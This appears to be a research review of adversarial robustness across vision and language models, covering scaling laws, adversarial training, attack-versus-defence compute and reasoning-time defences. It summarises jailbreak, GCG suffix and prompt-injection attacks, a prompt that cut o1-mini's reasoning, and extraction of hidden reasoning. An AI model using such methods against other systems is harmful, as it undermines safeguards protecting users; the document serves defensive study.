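Most large vision models have had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of them, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, attacks succeeded 3.2 percentage points less often against models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points less often against models ten times as large.

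Larger models usually have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. When the researchers fitted both factors together, they obtained

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

On this fit, ten times the data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point when model size is held constant. Data quality may matter more than quantity. DINOv2-G, a model with 1.14 billion parameters, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The fit predicts an attack success rate of about 20% for it, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest in a study that included models trained on billions of less carefully selected images.

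These results are much more encouraging than those for CIFAR-10, but the attacks were different. They included random shifts in colour and brightness, patterned masks over the picture, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and drawings or sculptures of the same things. None involved searching for the change that would do the most damage to a particular model. The study therefore measures something closer to average-case robustness, although it uses the term "adversarial". Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

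Training on a single kind of attack can give narrow protection. In one experiment, an image classifier fine-tuned on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks learned to handle masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Six people who took a similar test got more than 93% right even with the strongest masks, while the best of the five models compared got about 87% right.

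### Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet is a better guide than CIFAR-10 to how adversarial training works on realistic pictures. Its images are larger, it has 1,000 classes, and the usual perturbation budget is 4/255. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes much more compute, so researchers have fewer results and no scaling law comparable to the one for CIFAR-10.

A larger network may not be more robust if the attack used in training is too weak. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes adversarially training XCiT, a type of vision transformer, in three sizes. The largest network at first had 43.78% accuracy against AutoAttack, lower than the medium-sized network, although it did better than that network against a simpler ten-step PGD attack. When the researchers retrained it with a two-step attack, its accuracy against AutoAttack rose to 47.60%, higher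 than the medium-sized network's. The three networks had clean accuracies of 80% to 83% after standard training and about 10 points lower after adversarial training.

Small design choices also matter. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. Both normally begin by cutting the image into patches in a single step. Replacing that step with a short series of convolutions, which process the image gradually through small overlapping windows, significantly affected robustness, as did the details of the training. Comparing two network sizes can therefore mislead if the networks also differ in such details.

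The largest gain came from a much bigger dataset. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion web images, and then on ImageNet. To reduce computation, they used only two or three attack steps and trained mostly on images 84 pixels wide, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel-wide images. The networks processed 5.12 billion small images, then about 45 million larger ones.

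Their largest network, ViT-g, had a robust accuracy of 71.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. According to Amini and colleagues, the previous record for robust accuracy was 59.56%, by a network with a clean accuracy of 78.92%. MeanSparse later raised the older network's robust accuracy to 62.12%. Bunzel's survey lists that figure as the best ImageNet result, so it understates the robust accuracy that adversarial training has reached on ImageNet.

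ViT-g was 11.4 points more robust than the previous record holder and also more accurate on unaltered images. Most of the improvement probably came from the data and the training method, not the size of the network. ViT-H, a smaller network that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way, was only 1.2 points less robust, at 69.8%, and equally accurate on unaltered images. No experiment separates the effect of the web images from that of the other changes.

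The gain on ImageNet was much larger than any gain on CIFAR-10 since 2023. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so researchers have to rely on synthetic ones, whose imperfections lower the ceiling in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula from 90% to 84%. Wang and colleagues had a vast supply of real photographs. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the dataset, and may be a poor guide to tasks with plentiful real data.

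Training against one kind of change also protected only partly against others. ViT-g was trained on attacks within an ℓ∞ budget. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% against attacks within an ℓ2 budget, but 46.7% against attacks within an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. An ℓ1 budget lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal, which the attacks used in training did not do.

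## Language models: size, adversarial training and attack compute

An attacker can shift thousands of colour values in a picture at once, but text is made of whole tokens, so the attacker has to search for a combination that works. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that a single gradient calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier, while attacks on language models took thousands of evaluations. It argues that the natural limit on a text attacker is therefore computation rather than the size of the change.

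If computation is the limit, researchers can compare how much an attack and a defence each need. FAR.AI did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, published in final form at ICML 2025. Earlier results on whether larger models are more robust had been mixed. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were somewhat harder for human testers to break, but they compared only three sizes. Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with examples of bad behaviour, and this attack often worked better on larger models.

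### How FAR.AI set up the comparison

The researchers used two families of language models. The ten Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens with the same procedure, so they differ mainly in size. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a classifier, which left the models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are newer and more capable, but their developer has published less about their training.

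The researchers trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task. Small models did almost as well as large ones on most tasks, which makes it easier to separate robustness from ability. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
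| Film reviews (IMDB) | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Password match | Whether two strings are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether the model had given in.

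All three attacks add text to the prompt automatically. RandomToken tries random tokens, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's weights, and BEAST only needs to query the model. On StrongREJECT, the researchers counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack.

### Size without safety training

On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, larger models were no more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam. The researchers ran GCG for ten steps on some tasks and two on others, so the results can be compared across model sizes within a task, but not between tasks.

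Chance accounts for some of the irregularity. In a preliminary report from July 2024, Howe and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the same Pythia model, all saved during the last 3% of its pretraining (the initial training on general text). The resulting classifiers differed widely in robustness. Changing the saved version or the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Fine-tuning can apparently produce many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, but only some of them resist attack.

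The StrongREJECT results were steadier, with each larger Qwen2.5 model more robust than the one before. These chat models had already had safety training, unlike the classifiers. The researchers think larger models learn more from each safety example, so the same kind of safety training makes robustness improve more regularly with size. The models also differed much more in ability on this task. Without any attack, the smallest refused 56% of harmful requests and the largest 98%. A model that barely refuses without an attack may need only a weak one to make it comply, so the trend could partly reflect how well each model had learned the task.

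### How success grows with attack compute

The effect of attack compute was much more regular than the effect of size. If p is the attack success rate and C is the computation spent on the attack, the measurements roughly follow

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each model, task and attack. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so multiplying C by 100 multiplies the odds by 100^a. Suppose that a is 0.5 and an attack works 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. With 100 times the computation, the odds become 10 to 99 and the success rate about 9%. Another hundredfold increase brings it to about 50%.

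*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar regularity when an attacker repeats an attempt many times. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. In both formulas, more effort always helps the attacker, and they agree when success is close to certain because the remaining failure rate then shrinks as a power of effort in each.

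Each attack step runs the target model, so it takes more computation when the model is larger. To remove this effect, the FAR.AI researchers divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. Pretraining a Pythia model takes about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOPs per parameter, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. An attack that uses a millionth of that takes 12 seconds on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

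By this measure, larger models were usually still harder to attack, and extra compute often helped the attacker less against them. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on the spam task, where extra compute helped more against larger models. The number of attack steps needed rose with size for Pythia but stayed about the same for Qwen2.5. A larger Qwen2.5 classifier therefore took more compute to attack mainly because it took more compute to run.

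### A round of adversarial training

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack 200 examples from the original training set, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the results, with their correct labels, to a pool of attacked examples from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered.
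4. Save the model, so that it can be tested later on examples it has not seen.

The first round therefore used 200 attacked and 800 unaltered examples, and rounds from the fourth on used 800 attacked and 200 unaltered. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the researchers favoured recent ones and those the model found hardest. They also strengthened the attack over time, from 8 to 64 steps of GCG, because the model soon stopped making mistakes when the attack's strength was fixed.

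On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute worked about half the time against the original Pythia classifiers, but less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute.

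Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers often lose several points of accuracy on unaltered images. The difference may come from the threat model. The added tokens leave the original email intact, so a model can learn to ignore them without losing useful information. An attack that rewrote the email might force the model to ignore some useful information in order to resist it.

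### Fewer examples but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. For example, if a small model needs 12 rounds and a model ten times as large needs 3, the larger model learns from a quarter as many examples. But each of its rounds takes about ten times as much computation, so it uses about 30 units in total, compared with 12 for the small model. FAR.AI calls larger models more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient.

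For a developer who pays people to find attacks, sample efficiency matters most because each example is expensive regardless of model size. If a program generates the attacks, computation is the main cost, and training a smaller model for longer gives more robustness for the same money. That helps a developer building a spam filter, but not one who needs the abilities of a large model.

The attack schedule makes it harder to compare model sizes. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, and the attacks increased from 8 steps to 64 over each model's training. By the third round, the largest model was training on attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 11. The stronger attacks could explain part of the larger model's faster progress, but probably not all of it, because Howe and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 when models of all sizes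 trained on ten-step attacks. On film reviews, the success rate of a 30-step attack against the larger models fell to 50% after three rounds and below 20% after ten, while for the smaller models it levelled off at around 50%.

Relative to pretraining compute, adversarial training improved models of all sizes at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead without extending it.

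### Protection against attacks left out of training

Developers rarely know which attacks their models will face, so the FAR.AI researchers took Pythia classifiers trained against GCG at the end of the prompt and tested them on different attacks.

| Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| GCG in the same place, with twice as many steps | Models of all sizes kept much of their protection |
| BEAST, a weaker attack, in the same place | Models of all sizes were protected |
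| GCG text inserted 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG text at the beginning | No size was reliably protected |

A small model may learn only to give less weight to the last few tokens, while a larger one may learn something more general about text that doesn't belong. But the larger models don't seem to have learned to recognise such text anywhere in the prompt, since moving the attack to the beginning defeated them. This last result comes from a single run per model, because attacks at the beginning take much more computation.

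How far protection carries over also depends on the task. On the spam task, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was protected against adversarial text inserted 90% of the way through the input, but it was not protected on the harder harmlessness task.

Training on a weak attack, random tokens, gave a different result. It reduced GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75% but helped larger models little. The researchers suspect that training on any strange suffix is enough to improve a model that fails nearly every time, but that a model that already resists half the attacks needs better examples. The 2024 preliminary report had found the opposite, that only models above about 100 million parameters benefited. This reversal is a reason for caution about trends that appear in only one set of experiments.

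Other researchers have found sharper limits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results. One attack, HotFlip, replaces tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, making up to 512 edits. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up.

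| Reranker's training | HotFlip success | Average edits needed (512 if the attack failed) | Inserted-sentence success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| Against HotFlip | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| Against inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Against several attacks | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

Training against one attack did not protect against the other. Training against both protected against each, though HotFlip still succeeded nearly every time when allowed enough edits.

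Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models in this way. Their results help test one argument for studying robustness, which is that a chatbot in training will exploit errors in its reward model. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred their answers 46.3% of the time and those of chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. The improvement is small but statistically significant.

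### The offence-defence balance

FAR.AI's central graph shows how the attacker's costs change as the defender spends more. The horizontal axis is the computation spent on adversarial training, D. The vertical axis is the computation per email, A, that GCG needs for a 2% success rate on spam. Both are shares of pretraining compute on logarithmic scales, so moving a fixed distance along either axis multiplies the computation by a fixed factor. The points for each model size lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

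A = k × D^s

where s is the slope of the line and k sets its level, or height on the graph.

A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. All the slopes in the study were below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more than 2% of the time. The defender would need four times as much compute as before to double what the attacker needs, and 100 times as much to raise it tenfold.

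The defender gains even less when the attack differs from the one used in training. Earlier results had looked better for the defender. In an October 2024 talk, Gleave said the compute an attacker needed grew in proportion to the compute the defender used, which would be a slope of about 1.

### Could larger models eventually favour defenders?

A slope below 1 means that the balance shifts towards attackers if the model stays the same size. But developers also build larger models, and the lines for larger models are higher on FAR.AI's graph. The researchers conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

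Suppose a developer builds a model ten times as large, trains it on the same amount of text, and uses the same share of pretraining compute for adversarial training. The defence takes ten times as many FLOPs. If the new model's line is at the same level as the old one's, the attack also needs ten times as much compute, because every query runs a larger model, and the balance stays the same. If the new line is three times as high, the attack needs 30 times as much compute, and the balance shifts towards the defender even though the slope is still below 1. The prediction therefore depends on whether the level keeps rising with model size.

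It also depends on how quickly the level rises. Suppose adversarial training uses 1,000 times as much compute as a single attack. If every tenfold increase in model size triples the level, the two become equal after a little more than six increases. If each increase raises the level by only 50%, it takes about 17. FAR.AI's graph covers models from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which is about three tenfold increases, so both predictions go far beyond the data.

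Gleave, a co-author of the study, was less hopeful in the 2024 talk. Gleave said that defence still took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and that this balance did not seem to change much with model size. Larger models were harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so attackers would have reason to use more compute.

Comparing the compute used for a whole training run with the compute used for one attack is also a crude way to decide who has the advantage. A developer does adversarial training once, while an attacker who needs a new suffix for every email has to spend compute on each one, so the defender's position is better than the graph suggests. But if the attacker finds a suffix that works on many emails, they also spend the compute only once. And the 2% success rate offers little protection if the attacker needs only one success, because on average one in 50 emails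 will get through.

The forecast also assumes that the attacker keeps using the kind of automated search the model trained against, and doesn't use a more capable AI to invent new attacks. The level does rise in these experiments, but that is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### Results for chatbots and agents

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested how size affects the robustness of chatbots instead of classifiers. They attacked three Qwen2.5 chat models with 200 harmful requests and measured the computation needed to succeed on half of them. One attack was GCG. The other put each request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play, and required no search. The table gives this computation in teraFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs).

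| Parameters | GCG: cost of 50% success | GCG: success within ten steps | Templates: cost of 50% success | Templates: success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against a model about 15 times as large, mostly because the larger model takes more compute to run. Relative to model size, the compute needed for the attack rose by about a third. This is much closer to no change than to a tripling with each tenfold increase in model size.

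The compute needed for template attacks rose only 2.8 times, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as evidence that size gives little protection against attacks that need little compute. But this figure exaggerates the contrast with GCG, because it includes running a judge with 8 billion parameters on every answer, and the compute for that doesn't depend on the target's size. For the smallest target, the judge accounts for most of the 8.2 teraFLOPs. The success rates are a better comparison, and they support the same conclusion. Against the largest model, templates still worked on 94% of requests within ten attempts.

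Later stages of training can also undo earlier protection. The researchers tested saved versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented chatbot with 8 billion parameters. After it had trained on example answers, templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts. This rose to 67% after training on people's preferences, and to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In a separate test of reinforcement learning aimed at safety, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language succeeded 98% of the time before the training and 75% after it, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. For the status quo scenario, these results suggest that the kind and order of safety training matter as much as the amount.

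Other recent studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to jailbreak. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (correlation −0.64), but it compared only seven models and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only 31% of the time on a smaller Llama model with 3 billion. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, reports that gradient-based attacks worked better on larger models, the opposite of what Ehghaghi and colleagues found for GCG.

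Larger models are not consistently better at resisting prompt injection either. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing a task. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% of the time on one with 14 billion, which the researchers had compressed to fit on their hardware. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models acting as software agents. The larger model was safer within the Llama and Gemma families, but within Qwen2.5 the attack success rate rose from 20.9% with 14 billion parameters to 25.7% with 32 billion.

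Size can even be a disadvantage. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) used language models to rank search results and found that larger Gemma 3 models were generally easier to manipulate. Results for Qwen3 were erratic. One attack succeeded 75% of the time on the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3% of the time on the next size up. The larger Gemma models may be easier to manipulate because they are better at following instructions, including those an attacker has planted.

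Some evidence suggests that size helps. Zhang and colleagues put mislabelled examples in prompts and found that larger models were generally more robust, most clearly on a safety task. Even on that task, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Across these studies, model family and training often matter more than size. The results of a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) are consistent with this.

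### Cheaper adversarial training

Almost all of the computation in FAR.AI's adversarial training goes into finding attacks. Each step of the GCG attack takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes. At 64 steps, attacking 200 examples takes the equivalent of about 1.7 million forward passes, while training on 1,000 examples takes about 3,000. A faster way to generate attacked examples could greatly reduce the computation defenders need.

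Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. During training, the defender changes these numbers directly in the direction that does the most damage, much as projected gradient descent changes the colour values of an image. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any real text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this is far more efficient than generating real text attacks, and a method called MixAT adds some real attacks while taking a similar amount of time.

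*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training against impossible inputs can help against real ones. It studies simplified models that learn to predict numbers, and proves an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause by adding examples to the prompt. Larger adversarial changes to the embeddings during training lower this limit, which also depends on how unevenly the embeddings stretch different directions. The researchers added a penalty for this unevenness to the training and tested this method on six language models against six jailbreak attacks.

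Defenders may also be able to use less compute by training on shorter attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. If training on 10 tokens protected against 100, training on 20 would protect against about 400. This training doesn't help against adversarial text in a different position or attacks that use no suffix.

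Tamber and colleagues note that continuous training and MixAT often make chatbots less useful on ordinary tasks, although their own scoring models mostly kept or improved their performance.

FAR.AI's researchers suggest that such methods could change the slopes in favour of defenders. Greater efficiency alone would raise the compute an attack needs by a fixed factor, without changing the slope. If a new method gave the same protection for a hundredth of the compute, a defender with the same compute as before could do 100 times as much training. At a slope of 0.5, attacks would then need ten times as much compute, but each further doubling of the defender's compute would still multiply the attacker's by only 1.4. To change the slope, the new method would have to keep producing useful training examples after GCG stops doing so.

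## Computation at the time of use

Adversarial training happens before a model is released. A developer can also let the finished model use more inference compute, the computation it uses to answer one query. Reasoning models do this by writing intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Similarly, a Go program can search more moves before it plays.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's emails. A model that answers at once may follow that instruction, but one that reasons first can write down that the user wanted a summary, that the instruction came from the page, and that the two conflict. What the model writes becomes part of its input, so writing down the conflict can change what it does next.

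This kind of defence doesn't require the developer to predict the attack, unlike adversarial training and older ways of using inference compute. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, but the developer has to choose noise that suits the changes they expect an attacker to make.

### OpenAI's experiments

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks. They varied the defence by requesting more or less reasoning, and the attack by changing the length of the attacker's text, the number of attempts or the number of planted instructions.

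The simplest tasks were arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply that answer by 7. These goals are artificial, but they leave no doubt about whether an attack has worked.

One attack filled the space between the tags with examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The rate sometimes rose at first, probably because a model that reasons very little can't follow the attacker's pattern either. In a more realistic task, the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate reached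 zero in most settings.

The researchers also used an AI attacker that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. On the mathematics tasks, the attacker again succeeded less often when the model reasoned more, but the way the researchers measured reasoning may exaggerate the effect. They plotted success against the total compute the model used over all the attempts in a series. A series ends when an attack works, so early successes automatically appear at the low end of the compute scale.

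A test with human attackers avoids this problem. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| Requested level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
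| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level doubled the number of attempts needed, but 23 attempts is not many for a determined attacker. The reused prompts worked about equally well at the top three levels.

Longer reasoning also had little effect on some harmful requests, because it can't settle cases that OpenAI's rules leave open. The AI attacker could usually succeed within a few attempts by removing the obvious harmful intent and asking for general information on the subject. The rules often allowed the model to answer the new question, but the automatic grader still counted the answer as harmful. When the researchers tested 35 known jailbreaks on 60 requests that clearly broke the rules, robustness rose almost steadily as the model reasoned longer.

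Two stronger attacks kept working. In one, the attacker had white-box access and could insert arbitrary embeddings in place of real tokens. Reasoning helped when the attacker inserted only a few embeddings, but inserting enough of them still broke the model. The other attack used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images whose pixel values had been changed by up to 16/255 of their range to fool other models. Against a version of o1 that accepts images, this attack succeeded 46% of the time when the model reasoned little and 39% of the time when it reasoned most.

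An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to fool, although o1-preview mostly resisted it. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. The researchers think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might provoke deliberately. Harder cases could also cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

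### Reasoning that an attacker can see or use

OpenAI's tests counted only the final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the reasoning is visible. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set the reasoning length at values from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They forced a model to answer when it reached the limit and added "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it stopped early.

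When only the final answer was counted, the results resembled OpenAI's. As reasoning went from shortest to longest, the rate at which QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and the rate at which it kept a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts told the models to resist such attacks, and longer reasoning gave them more chance to apply that instruction. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed with longer reasoning.

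The results reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning text instead. In tests with planted instructions, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 went from keeping its reasoning free of the attacker's content in about 90% of cases to doing so in fewer than 20%. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

The argument for this is simple. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is at least

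1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carries a minimum leak risk of p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one leak is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A fixed minimum is doubtful, because a model that has recognised an attack may be less likely to reveal anything afterwards. But producing more visible text cannot undo an earlier leak.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked password or a set of dangerous instructions is useful to an attacker even if it appears only in the visible reasoning. But an attacker who plants instructions in a document usually needs the model to act on them, and a model that quotes them but ignores them has done no harm. Wu and colleagues accept that the large drop on planted instructions is less worrying for this reason.

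Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools to act before it finishes reasoning, for example to send a message or run a program. Each step then gives it another chance to do harm that a later correction can't reverse. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. The model had no real tools and only wrote out the calls, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

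### Inputs the model can't interpret

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the weak results on images. Its "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", or RICH, is that extra computation helps more when a model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model can't apply a rule to an image if the attack prevents it from recognizing what the image shows. Adversarial training can preserve this ability, so models that are already robust should gain the most from extra computation.

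The researchers illustrate this with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) with no adversarial training, described it as a person swimming. The researchers gave this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2, an adversarially trained version of LLaVA, described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

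For a stronger test, McDonald and colleagues used white-box attacks on three versions of LLaVA: the original, Delta2, and FARE, which had received only light adversarial training of the part that processes images. The attacker altered a picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt as a crude form of extra computation, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. The table gives the average number of attack steps needed.

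| Model and perturbation budget | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Original, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, no attack broke Delta2 within 100 steps. The more robust models gained more, as the hypothesis predicts, and FARE gained more at the smaller budget, where the images were closer to its training data. But most of the improvement came from the first copy, which gives the model a rule and the correct answer as well as more text to process. Going from one copy to five raised Delta2's average by only 12 steps, and each of the two averages has a standard error of about 8 to 10 steps. The experiment therefore suggests that robust models make more use of an instruction, and is weaker evidence that computation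 itself protects them.

The researchers then returned to the Attack-Bard images and asked models to describe each picture before choosing one of 30 labels. This raised the original model's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5%, FARE's from 56.0% to 65.5% and Delta2's from 62.0% to 73.0%. Only FARE's and Delta2's gains met the researchers' standard of statistical significance, but they exceeded the original model's gain by just 6 and 9 images out of 200. Delta2 scored almost the same on the unaltered pictures, so the attack barely affected it and reasoning helped it about as much as it usually would. Size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training, since models with 72 and 90 billion parameters gained 5 points and half a point, respectively, in a harder version with 1,000 labels.

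The closest comparison with OpenAI's work used InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens helped it little before the researchers adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images, but helped significantly afterwards. Versions fine-tuned with a smaller perturbation budget started out more robust on the attacked images but improved less with reasoning, which does not fit the idea that the most robust models gain the most. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the possible gain.

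They give two answers to the problem of exposed reasoning. Robust models gain a lot from relatively little extra computation, so they have less reasoning to expose. Repeating part of the prompt also adds computation, and it generates no reasoning that could leak, but it applies only when the developer can write a useful instruction in advance. Neither answer makes long reasoning safe for an agent that acts while it reasons.

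### Conditions for a benefit

Longer reasoning mainly helps a model follow a rule under attack by helping it apply the rule to unfamiliar inputs. Zaremba and colleagues note that the model must first know the rule and be able to separate instructions from data, and that the rule must cover the case. The other two studies add that the model must interpret the input correctly and that the attacker must gain nothing from the reasoning itself.

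| Situation | What is missing | Likely effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction in a document; reasoning hidden; no action before the answer | Nothing | Fewer successful attacks |
| Harmful request reworded as a general question | A clear rule | Little change |
| Altered image; model without adversarial training | Correct interpretation of the input | Little change |
| Secret in the prompt; reasoning visible | Protection of the reasoning | More leaks |
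| Agent that can use tools while it reasons | A check before each action | More chances to cause harm |

The reasoning must also be able to change the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning often doesn't change whether a model refuses a request. They tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing gives 50%). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the text seemed to weigh both sides.

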